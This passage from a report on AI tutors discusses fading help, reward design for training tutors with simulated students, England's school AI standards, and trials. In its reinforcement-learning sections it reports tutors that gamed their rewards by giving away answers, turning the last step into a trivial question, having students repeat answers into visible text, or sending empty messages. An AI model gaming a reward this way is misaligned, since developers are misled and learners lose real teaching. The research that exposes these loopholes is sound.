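| 3 | She also picks easy, medium or hard sums | She uses a check that the tutor names, then it marks | She asks, and the tutor offers only after two failed attempts |
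| 4 | She proposes a goal after looking at last week's results | She chooses the check, and the tutor marks every three sums | She says what she has tried |
| 5 | She plans each session, and the tutor asks one question | She marks six sums, then the tutor marks them | Tutor waits, and comments later on one request |
| 6 | She plans the whole week, and the tutor comments at the end | Tutor marks the sums she doubts and one other | Tutor waits and makes no comment |
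| 7 | She plans the week without comment | Tutor marks everything on the last day | She chooses between the tutor, a book and a person |
| 8 | She plans without the tutor | She checks without the tutor | She can ask her teacher |

In week 4, the learner proposes practising sums like 1/5 + 2/5 because she always gets them right. If the tutor overruled her, it would be planning for her again, so it shows her last week's results and asks which kind of sum she got wrong most often. She sees that she got only three of nine right when the denominators were 3 and 4, and she changes her goal.

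In week 5, she checks six sums and marks them all correct. Two are wrong, including 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7. The tutor asks her to compare 3/7 with a half, and she notices that she started with more than a half, added something and ended up with less. For the next few sessions, the tutor goes back to naming the checking method, as it did in week 3. It leaves its support for planning and asking for help unchanged, because she is doing both well. If it moved all three back, she would lose decisions she had already learned to make.

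The extra sum that the tutor marks in week 6 should be chosen at random from those the learner felt sure about. If the tutor marked only the sums she doubted, her confident mistakes would go unnoticed. By week 7 the tutor mostly answers questions, and her parents may think it has stopped working, so someone should tell them in advance that it will say less.

In week 8 she works on paper at school. On Monday she solves 12 mixed problems and marks them herself, and her teacher marks them separately to see which errors she caught. On Wednesday she chooses what to practise, and the teacher checks whether her choice fits Monday's mistakes. On Friday she gets a page about subtracting fractions, which is new to her, with her teacher nearby if she wants help.

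A pupil catches three of her four errors on Monday and chooses the right kind of calculation on Wednesday. On Friday she spends 15 minutes stuck on 3/4 − 2/3 and never puts her hand up. When her teacher asks why, she says she was waiting to see if a hint would come. The tutor can leave planning and checking to her from now on, but it should go back to asking whether she wants help, and her teacher should do the same in class, until she starts asking for it herself.

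## Turning independence into a training reward

A company can instruct an AI tutor when to give and withdraw help, but the model may not follow those instructions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave away the solution in 35.2 per cent of its conversations, even though it had been instructed to behave like a tutor. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the reward can be based on a whole practice conversation instead of a single answer.

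Training a tutor takes thousands of practice conversations, more than any child could sit through, so developers use a simulated student, a language model that plays the learner. The tutor learns to please the rater if its scores come from ratings, but if they come from testing the student, what it learns depends on the test.

### Retesting the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used their method, TutorRL, to train one small language model to teach mathematics to another, which played the student. They chose problems that the student model solved alone between 1 and 60 per cent of the time. Tutor and student exchanged up to 16 messages, and then the student tried the problem several more times with the whole conversation in view. A third model rejected the conversation if the tutor had given away the answer or taught unhelpfully.

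The reward for each conversation was:

r = s + (p − 1)λ

Here s is the share of the student's final attempts that were correct, and p is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation on every reading and 0 if the judge rejects it on any. The developer chooses λ, the penalty for a rejection.

Suppose one tutor states the answer, and the student copies it correctly 95 per cent of the time. Another asks questions, and the student gets 60 per cent right. Without a penalty, the first tutor's reward is 0.95 and the second's is 0.60. With λ at 0.5, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.45, below the second's. Once λ is above 1, no rejected conversation can score higher than an accepted one, because s never exceeds 1.

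| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's solve rate, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty for revealing answers, the tutor learned to give them away. Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned to avoid it, for example by reducing the last step to a question like "2+3=?". The highest penalty nearly stopped the leaks, but the rise in the solve rate shrank by 15 points. Students may not have learned any less, since a student who copies the answer from the conversation learns nothing about the method. The solve rate counts both copying and learning, so a developer cannot use it to determine which penalty is best. The figures also move up and down between penalties of 0.75 and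 1.25, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affect them too.

The judge checked for leaks and helpfulness, but a reply can pass both checks and still be factually wrong. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had GPT-5 check 1,000 replies from TutorRL's tutor, and it accepted 39.8 per cent as factually correct. GPT-5 accepted 96.2 per cent of its own replies, though it may grade those leniently. Even so, a reward for teaching mathematics needs a separate check that the mathematics is right.

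Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning more accurately, and that they had not tried their tutor with real students.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test in a method they call EDUARDO. They paired each problem with a second one that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. For example, the tutor might help the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the student then has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50, on the test. Before the test, a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student can reread only what it wrote itself.

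The reward starts from the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If the student solves such problems 40 per cent of the time before the conversation and 70 per cent afterwards, the reward is the gain of 0.3 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.6, or 0.5. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent also gives a reward of 0.5, so the tutor is not rewarded less for teaching a student who already knows a lot. If the score falls, the reward is the change in score without the division, so a drop from 40 to 30 per cent gives −0.1.

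A judge rejects the conversation if the tutor gets the mathematics wrong or hands over the solution, and a rejected conversation earns a reward of −0.2 however much the student improved. Handing over the solution includes naming the method before the student has tried anything, and asking a question that does the key step for the student. The tutor may still demonstrate an idea on a different example.

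That strictness matters when comparing papers. Macina and colleagues found handovers in 83 per cent of conversations with TutorRL's tutor and 93 per cent of conversations with the untrained model it came from. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29.3 per cent for the same untrained model. The two teams used different judges and definitions, so a company that advertises a low handover rate should also publish how it counts handovers.

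Under the new test, telling the student the answer no longer helps, so the gates might be unnecessary. Macina and colleagues checked this by retraining their smallest tutor with parts of the method removed.

| Version of the smallest tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |

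Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, because doing so didn't lower its reward. The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the method or copied it into its own messages, which stayed visible in the test. This kind of training compares several conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor more likely to repeat what it did in those with higher rewards. If giving the solution and asking questions both earn 0.24, training favours neither. With the gates, giving the solution earns −0.2 and asking questions still earns 0.24. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.02, so asking questions is 0.22 above average and giving the solution is 0.22 below.

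The tutors found other loopholes during development. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it also appeared in the part of the conversation that wasn't hidden. Others sent messages with no content while the student improved through its own attempts. The researchers read conversations to look for such tricks, and the correctness gate now also rejects a tutor that dictates what the student should write.

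They trained each version only once, at one size, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The jump from 31 to 61 per cent is large enough to take seriously. Even with the gates, nearly a third of the smallest tutor's conversations contained a handover, compared with 9 per cent for the largest.

### How fading disappeared

The reward names no teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show what the test encouraged. Macina and colleagues compared their largest tutor with its untrained version in 100 conversations based on real tutoring transcripts and sorted the messages into 13 kinds of move.

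| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Most of this looks like better teaching. The gates directly discouraged explaining and supplying answers, but did not require the tutor to ask for justifications. The tutor probably learned to do so because a student who writes out a reason can reuse it in the test.

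During training, the share of tutor moves that set the student independent work fell to 0.0 per cent. Macina and colleagues treat this move as support fading and say that training removed it because its benefit lies beyond a single problem. Letting the student struggle alone might have made later problems easier, but each conversation covered only one problem and ended in a test.

The explanation is convincing, though they did not test it by training a tutor over several problems. Another possible explanation is that guiding questions led this student to write more useful steps than it wrote alone. The count also covers only one way to fade support. Another is to draw the chocolate bar for one sum and leave it out of the next, but a tutor cannot learn to do this from conversations about a single sum.

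Another result supports the same conclusion. On a separate set of 494 problems, the untrained version ended 82 per cent of conversations itself, while the trained tutor ended 53 per cent and ran into a limit in the rest. After training, the average number of messages rose from 7.1 to 9.5. The reward shrank when individual messages were too long, but there was no penalty for sending another message.

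Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, saw the same tendency with a very different reward. A judge model scored each conversation on eight qualities, including guidance, emotional support and help with metacognition, and the reward did not include any test of the student. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, and the average conversation grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Chang and colleagues then made two changes to how they combined the scores, and afterwards added a penalty for extra turns. With the penalty, conversations shrank from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and the average score rose slightly, but the scores for guidance and adaptivity fell.

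A penalty for length, like any reward for low usage, could teach a tutor to cut the student off. Chang and colleagues guard against this by giving unfinished conversations no reward and by never letting the length penalty push a score below the bottom of its band. A long lesson in the top band, from 0.8 to 1, therefore keeps a score of at least 0.8, and a brief but mediocre lesson cannot outscore it. These rules protect the student within one conversation, but they don't measure whether she needs fewer conversations next month.

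### Three sessions and a test a month later

Suppose two tutors each teach a pupil to add fractions over three sessions. The first gives the same hints throughout. The second gives hints in the first session, fewer in the next and hardly any in the last. After each session, the pupils take a short test, and each tutor's reward is its pupil's normalised gain. A month later, the pupils take an unassisted test.

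| Invented tutor | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total reward | Unassisted score a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps hinting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Fades its hints | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 65% |

The second tutor earns a lower reward for the session because its pupil spends part of the time looking for a common denominator and sometimes doesn't find it. But she gets practice in finding one, which the first tutor's pupil never gets. A developer who rewards each session would therefore choose the first tutor, by 1.5 to 1.2, while one who rewards the delayed test would choose the second, by 20 points.

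Adding the delayed test to the session rewards does not necessarily solve the problem. If the test counts w times as much as a session's gain, the first tutor earns 1.5 + 0.45w and the second earns 1.2 + 0.65w, so the second earns more only when w is above 1.5. With a weight of 1, the first tutor still earns more, 1.95 to 1.85. Many reinforcement learning systems also discount rewards that arrive late, which would lower the test's effective weight. It is simpler to leave the session gains out of the reward and use them only to show the teacher how the lessons are going.

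The example shows that a developer can measure learning honestly after every session and still train the wrong tutor. Its scores are invented, so it is not evidence of how often fading helps.

### What a reward for independence would need

The following reward combines parts of the systems above with the kind of test a school would trust. It is not a published method.

The reward has to cover many sessions, because fading takes place across them. Its main part has to be an unassisted test some weeks after the last session, with new problems that use the skills the learner must be able to apply alone. It also needs a penalty for handover, in case the test doesn't detect the harm handover causes. Learners who leave have to be counted, because a tutor could otherwise raise its average score by driving away anyone who struggles.

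For a group of pupils, the reward could be:

R = G − 0.2H − 0.2A

G is the normalised gain from a test before the first session to the delayed test. H is the share of conversations in which the tutor hands over a step that the pupil must learn to do alone. A is the share of pupils who stop using the tutor early and then fail the delayed test. A pupil who stops early and passes does not count as abandoned, since she may have finished learning.

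Suppose three tutors each teach 100 pupils who score 20 per cent at the start, and pupils who leave early still score 20 per cent at the end.

| Invented tutor | Score of pupils who stayed | Score of all pupils | G | H | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps hinting | 46% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Fades gradually | 67% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Stops helping after one session | 70% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

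The third tutor has the best results among pupils who stayed, so a developer who tested only those pupils would choose it. When the pupils who left also take the test, it ties with the tutor that keeps giving hints. The penalty for abandonment then puts it last. This penalty partly counts the same harm twice, because pupils who leave already lower the average. A developer may still want to include the penalty, since a child who gives up on a tutor may be less willing to ask for help with the next topic.

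The weights of 0.2 are a matter of judgement. Too high a handover penalty would produce a tutor that never gives way, like the one that questioned the girl until she closed the tablet. Under this formula, a handover in one conversation out of ten lowers the reward by only 0.02, so the tutor can still settle a decision for a pupil who is truly stuck. EDUARDO's gates are harsher, because one handover cancels the reward for the whole conversation. Such a strict rule suits short exercises with a simulated student better than a term with a child.

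G also measures only the skills in the test. If the test contains only sums, G does not reward the tutor for handing over planning, checking or the decision to ask for help. The delayed test would have to include those too, for example by asking the pupil to mark her own work and choose what to practise next. Otherwise training could remove the handover of planning, just as it removed independent work from EDUARDO.

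### Who has come close

Nobody appears to have published a tutor that trains on all four parts, but several projects have used some of them.

Bassen and colleagues came closest to a long horizon with real learners. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, their program chose assignments for people taking an online course. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the program's reward was based on the difference between test scores before and after the course. The program compared well with two simpler methods on learning, number of assignments and dropout taken together. But learners took the final test when the course ended, and the program chose their assignments without controlling how much help they got.

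*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) includes memory in the reward. The tutor earns a reward when a learner acquires new knowledge and a further reward when a review makes that knowledge last longer. The method describes memory by its half-life, the time it takes for the chance of recall to fall by half. If a review lengthens a fact's half-life from seven days to 14, the chance of recalling it after 28 days rises from about 6 to 25 per cent. This rewards a tutor for considering later recall, but the half-life is an estimate from a model of memory, and remembering a fact is only part of working without help.

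*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds forgetting to the simulated student, whose mastery of an idea decays when the conversation has not touched on it for a while. This gives the tutor an incentive to return to old material.

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested a trained policy with people. The policy only decided when students working on a reading task could use a chatbot, and its reward drew on theories of metacognition, mental effort and productive failure. In a laboratory study of 105 university students, those with timed access scored higher on a test afterwards than those with unrestricted access, and judged their own performance more accurately. An exploratory comparison suggested that they also made fewer errors and spent less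 time on the task than students who had no chatbot. The study supports training a policy to decide when help should be available. But because the reward included no delayed test, the study cannot show that a policy would learn to produce lasting independence.

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to order lessons and exercises since the 1960s, with mixed but encouraging results. In 2019, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the attempts that had reached real students. Over half of the trained policies beat every alternative in the study that tested them, according to *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023). *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports from the same review that the approach worked best when theories from psychology limited what the program could do.

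A program that can write any message has to discover fading among countless other ways to teach. A developer could instead build Wood's five levels of help into the program and train it only to decide when to move between them. The program would then need far less data because it would have so few choices to learn.

A trained policy may not help every student. Shen (2019), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, compared trained policies with random choices in a series of experiments. Some types of student learned significantly more with the trained policy, while others learned equally well either way. A reward for fading support therefore needs a separate check on how weaker students do, just as a class does.

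### What simulated students leave out

The student in TutorRL and EDUARDO is a frozen model, so training never changes it. Everything it seems to have learned is in the text of the conversation, and without that text it is exactly as it was before the lesson. Waiting before the test makes no difference if the student keeps the text, because it can read it equally well after a minute or a month. It also does not get tired or come to rely on hints. Such a student could therefore not produce the difference between the two invented fractions tutors' scores of 45 and 65 per cent.

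Even on a single problem, the frozen student's gains are a poor measure of teaching quality. In EDUARDO's test, the competent tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, but two tutors that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and they use other benchmarks to rank tutors.

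A more realistic simulated student needs some variables that change. PEARL's student has a level of mastery for each piece of knowledge, which the conversation can alter, and five general traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. Human experts who saw single replies could tell real students from simulated ones 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the traits do not change with the tutoring, so the simulation cannot show a tutor wearing down a student's perseverance by doing too much. Chang and colleagues say they do not model long-term learning.

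In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated students from the records of real learners. They first trained a model on many people's chess games, English essays or answers to mathematics problems, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. They measured how closely each copy's responses matched its person's (fidelity) and how often it gave the correct response after guidance (responsiveness). For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 to play the same people.

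| | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The chess figures show that asking a capable model to act like a particular person does not make it repeat that person's mistakes. The advantage is much smaller in mathematics, the subject closest to the fractions example.

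Responsiveness is harder to interpret. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance after the fact, and the target was the correct move or answer. The real learners never saw the guidance, so nobody knows whether they would have followed it. A score of 0.92 therefore means the simulated student is easy to teach, which may make it less like a child. Adults who used CoMeT took up the first level of help only 37 per cent of the time. That figure measures something different, but a tutor trained on students who nearly always follow hints will be badly prepared for students who ignore them.

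Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor using the general model from the first stage as the simulated student, not the copies adapted to individual players. The tutor earned a reward when its advice led this student to a better move. Eight competitive players then rated samples of the advice without knowing which tutor had written it. They found no misleading errors in 90.5 per cent of the tutor's replies, compared with 75.7 per cent before reinforcement learning and 71.6 per cent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The first tutor's reward also included checks on teaching style and on the accuracy of its board descriptions, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, so the choice of simulated student may not explain the whole difference between the two. No learner took lessons from any of these tutors. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to simulate how students retain and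 forget knowledge over many conversations.

Dependence is harder to simulate than forgetting, which researchers have studied for a long time. A designer has to guess how much each hint reduces a pupil's willingness to work alone, because no study of children has measured it, and the result can depend entirely on that guess. Suppose a simulated pupil has a 75 per cent chance of solving a sum she tries if her tutor hints in all three sessions, and a 70 per cent chance if it hints only in the first. Each session with hints also makes her less likely to try at all.

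| Assumed drop in the chance of trying, per session with hints | Solved alone after three sessions with hints | Solved alone after one session with hints | Tutor that training would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75.0% | 70.0% | Keeps hinting |
| 2 points | 70.5% | 68.6% | Keeps hinting |
| 5 points | 63.8% | 66.5% | Fades |

The turning point is a drop of about 3.2 points. A designer who believes in fading could assume a drop of five points, train a tutor that fades, and present the fading as a discovery, though the tutor has only learned the designer's assumption. To put a measured number in the table, researchers would have to vary how much help children get and then record whether they attempt problems alone.

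Training directly on children would avoid these assumptions but is hardly feasible. A typical EDUARDO run makes 100 updates to the tutor, each based on 256 conversations, and takes 10 to 12 hours. If each update had to wait a month for a delayed test, the run would take more than eight years. The method also compares 16 conversations that start with the same student and the same problem, but a child who learns to add fractions in one conversation can't start the next one without that knowledge.

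Developers can still compare finished tutors in trials with real pupils. A developer could use simulated students to train two versions, one that keeps giving hints and one that gradually withdraws them, then compare both in a school trial, with an unassisted test some weeks later. Before the trial, the developer should record which version gets better results with the simulated students. If the other version gets better results with real pupils, the simulation needs correcting before it is used to train the next tutor.

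## Writing the objective into product rules, standards and contracts

Most schools buy an AI tutor rather than train their own, so they can influence it only through the instructions that accompany each conversation, the official standards the supplier claims to meet, and the contract.

### What instructions can and cannot secure

Anyone can change a tutor's instructions in a minute, but models do not follow them reliably. In Li and colleagues' trial across 19 universities, one professor rewrote the instructions several times and found that the tutor "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

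Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance*, partly blame the habit of writing everything into a single hidden prompt. The same text has to make the model explain freely when a pupil asks what a denominator is and hold back when she asks for the next step. A developer who tightens the wording because the model gives too much away may also make its explanations worse.

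In the MALA prototype, a language model classifies each message and passes it to one of four modules, each with its own instructions. One gives hints, one explains concepts, one comments on the pupil's own attempt, and the last handles everything else, including attempts to get round the rules. Before writing a hint, the hint module works out the smallest useful amount of information in a step the pupil doesn't see. Because each module has its own instructions, a developer can correct the hints without changing the explanations.

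That is a sensible way to build a tutor, though the paper supports it more with argument than with tests, and the classifier can make mistakes too. MALA also helps with single exercises rather than planning a pupil's study. Better instructions can control a tutor's next message, but someone still has to tell the tutor that a pupil should need less help than she did last month.

### England's standards for AI products in schools

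England has official guidance on how much help an AI product should give. The Department for Education published *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges, in January 2025 and added a section on cognitive development in January 2026. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) links this guidance to pupils' own idea of a "schools mode".

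The table applies the main rules to the girl who is adding 1/2 and 1/3.

| What the product should do | With the fractions tutor | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start with hints or partial steps, then add detail | It asks what size of piece fits both fractions before it mentions sixths | How quickly to add detail |
| Show a full solution only after a genuine attempt | She has to try the sum first | What counts as genuine |
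| Create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a switch to a mode that gives solutions more readily | She can't simply open the writing assistant and paste in the sum | How much friction is enough |
| Detect and report when a learner offloads her thinking | The teacher sees that she pressed "show solution" | What the teacher or tutor does next |
| Publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates | The company states what pupils should gain and how it will check | Which outcomes to measure |
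| Avoid designs that prolong use for engagement or revenue | It lets her leave when she says she has finished | How to tell a useful question from a delaying one |

A "genuine attempt" is the hardest of these to define. If any typed number counts, a pupil can enter 7 and get the solution, but requiring a sensible method would exclude a child who doesn't know what a third is. Judging by the CoMeT sessions, a workable definition is a reply that addresses the step in question, whether or not it is right.

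The reports on offloading are useful because the Department for Education asks for two figures, how often pupils ask the tutor to do their thinking and how much of that work it does. Suppose a pupil asks for the solution on 12 of her 30 problems in September, and the tutor gives it on six. In October the company makes the tutor stricter, and it refuses all 12 of her requests on another 30 problems. The share of problems the tutor solved has fallen from 20 per cent to zero because the tutor changed, while she still asks for the solution on 40 per cent of them.

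Both figures can be wrong. The standards list pasted text as a sign of offloading, although a pupil may paste a paragraph she wrote herself in another program. An answer she copies by hand from another chatbot leaves no sign.

The limits on use are stricter than most companies would choose. A product should have time limits that the pupil cannot bypass, and a teacher who overrides one must record the reason. It should not change how it responds when a pupil tries to end the conversation, or keep questioning her without a clear teaching purpose. These rules restrain a tutor from prolonging use, but they do not identify dependence, since a pupil can depend on a tutor she uses for only 20 minutes a day.

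### Nothing in the standards makes help shrink

Suppose that in September the tutor helps a pupil with 1/2 + 1/3 by giving her a hint, then a partial step and, after she has tried, the full solution. In June it gives her the same sequence of help with 1/4 + 1/3. Both times it has followed the rules on answers, which require help to go from less to more within one problem. No rule in the part on cognitive development requires the tutor to give her less help in June than in September.

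The impact plan comes closest to making independence the objective, but it lets the company choose the outcome measure. If the company chose the score on an unassisted test and reviewed it every term, a school could see whether pupils were becoming independent. The company could also choose the number of problems pupils complete, which would not show this.

The rule that products should not give "complete worked examples by default" may get in the way of fading, because the best evidence for fading comes from lessons that begin with such an example. The rule allows exceptions for specific cases, such as reviewing what a pupil already knows, but a beginner has no earlier knowledge to review. The words "by default" seem to allow a teacher to switch on worked examples for pupils who are new to a skill, and a contract should state this explicitly.

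It is still unsettled how strictly these rules will be interpreted. The University of Oxford is preparing a resource with the department, and its *Call for Submissions* invites imagined products and conversations that illustrate what the standards mean in practice.

Suppliers also assess their own products. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* marks the product both "Aligned" and "Not applicable" on cognitive development. The company has a fair reason, since only teachers use the AI features, but a head teacher who reads only "Aligned" could think that somebody had checked the effect on pupils. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* gives schools a useful list of questions for suppliers, with examples of strong and weak answers, but the company is itself a supplier and illustrates the answers with its own maths tutor, Skye.

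### Learning modes in general chatbots

Many pupils will use a general chatbot instead of a school product, and the three best-known chatbots each have a setting for learners. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025. It replies with guiding questions, hints and short quizzes. At launch, it ran on standing instructions rather than a specially trained model. Anthropic introduced learning mode in Claude for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other users that August. Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, also in August 2025.

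All three began as options that learners could turn on or off. A pupil could leave study mode in the middle of a conversation, and at launch OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock it on. Under England's standards, products should add friction at this point. Companies often change such settings, so a school should get written confirmation of the current ones.

None of the three companies announced a rule for reducing help from one week to the next. OpenAI did say it was exploring goals and progress tracking across conversations, which a tutor would need in order to fade its help over a term.

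The companies have also published general principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. This is close to the distinction between skills that may stay supported and skills that a learner must have alone, but a ten-year-old can hardly make that judgement about fractions. Her teacher has to make it for her in the list of skills. Anthropic limits its own app to adults, so children will probably use Claude mainly through other companies' products, whose instructions can include that list.

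In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. These principles focus on safety and on support from people in the teenager's life. The Model Spec's warnings about reliance mainly concern emotional reliance and isolation, so they would not cover a cheerful pupil with plenty of friends who cannot plan an essay without ChatGPT.

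A label such as "study mode" or "tutor" is weak evidence of how a product will affect learning. Meltzer reports in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* that a Stanford review of 52 studies found that AI tools made for education were not necessarily better than general chatbots.

### Two trials in ordinary university courses

Two randomised trials show how far the results can vary when teachers run AI tools in their own courses. Both involved university students.

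Li and colleagues let each instructor design the AI for their own class. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later, then compared each class's results with its results from earlier years. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Instructors built 33 kinds of tool, including coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice and simulated clients for students to interview. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

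The gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams without AI has a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The estimates show no clear change in engagement, such as attendance or completed homework (−0.07, range −0.35 to 0.20), or in students' ratings of the course or its instructor (−0.11, range −0.31 to 0.10).

In a separate survey, students who thought the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who thought it had made the course worse by 16 to 1. Only students with access to the AI took the survey, and fewer than half of those invited responded. A company could advertise that figure even though the ordinary course evaluations, which also covered classes without the AI, showed no improvement.

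The trial was too small to show which tools worked, as Li and colleagues say. It is good evidence for a course in which the teacher decides what the AI is for, but much weaker evidence for buying any one of the 33 designs.

The University of Maryland took the opposite approach and offered one tool to many courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the university wanted to test the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students, and 15 randomly chosen instructors added it to their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected.

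| Effect of access | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 standard deviations | −0.29, which could be chance |
| Participation in online course activities | −0.90 standard deviations | A similar fall |

Among students whose parents had not been to university, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large as among other students.

These are large losses for a tool that only about 15 per cent of the students with access opened. Some 40 per cent of those who opened it had a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks such low use makes the reported effects unbelievable, and a rough calculation supports him. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report, gives the loss in sections of the same course as 4.12 points out of 100. If the assistant harmed only the 15 per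 cent who opened it, they would have lost about 27 points each on average.

So either access changed something for the other 85 per cent, or the difference has another cause. Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost and an author of the study, suggests the first explanation in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Students may have taken the official assistant as a sign that AI was welcome, and turned to other chatbots. That would fit the fall in participation, but differences between instructors or courses are at least as likely a cause. With 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers or a few courses with less online work could change the averages considerably.

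Final grades are also a poor measure of what students can do alone. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* describes a study of more than 500,000 grades at a university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose sharply in courses heavy in writing and coding, mainly where homework counted for much of the grade. A grade can rise because a chatbot did the homework, so comparing classes by their grades may favor the class that used chatbots most.

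The Maryland trial is more informative about default settings than about harm. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but its default mode answered directly, and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode on. The researchers classed 73.8 per cent of requests as asking for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent as asking for comments on the student's own work. A school that wants a tutor has to make tutoring the default, because busy teachers will mostly leave the settings unchanged.

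A stricter rule about access would not necessarily have helped. In Rotter and colleagues' study of timed access, students did better when a program decided when they could use a chatbot. But *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which students who had to study alone before using the tutor learned less than students who had it throughout. When the wait ended, the students who had studied alone sent the tutor a burst of questions, which seemed to disrupt their studying. Because these results conflict, a contract should set firm requirements for what pupils must be able to do at the end and leave the supplier some freedom over the method.

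### What the school pays for

A contract that pays by the minute gives the supplier a reason to prolong use, and England's standards forbid suppliers to prolong use for revenue. Suppose two tutors each teach for 30 weeks. The first always gives the same hints, and pupils use it for 40 minutes every week. The second fades its help, and weekly use falls steadily from 40 minutes to 10. The school could pay either 2p a minute or £16 a pupil plus up to £4 for results on an unassisted test.

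| Invented tutor | Minutes per pupil | Gain over the comparison group | Paid by the minute | Fixed fee plus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps hinting | 1,200 | None | £24 | £16 |
| Fades its help | 750 | 0.2 standard deviations | £15 | £20 |

Under the first arrangement, the supplier loses £9 a pupil by teaching better.

Measuring use in minutes can also make a promising product look like a failure. Barshay reports on Goblins, a maths practice website available to 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Their teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped by text, speech or drawing. Only 6 per cent of the pupils used it for half an hour a week, a common target for such software. But half of all the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it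 less or not at all.

The study cannot show that Goblins caused the difference, since keener pupils may have done more problems and scored higher anyway. The number of problems solved is still a better early sign than minutes spent, but payment should not depend on it either, because a tutor can raise that number by giving away answers.

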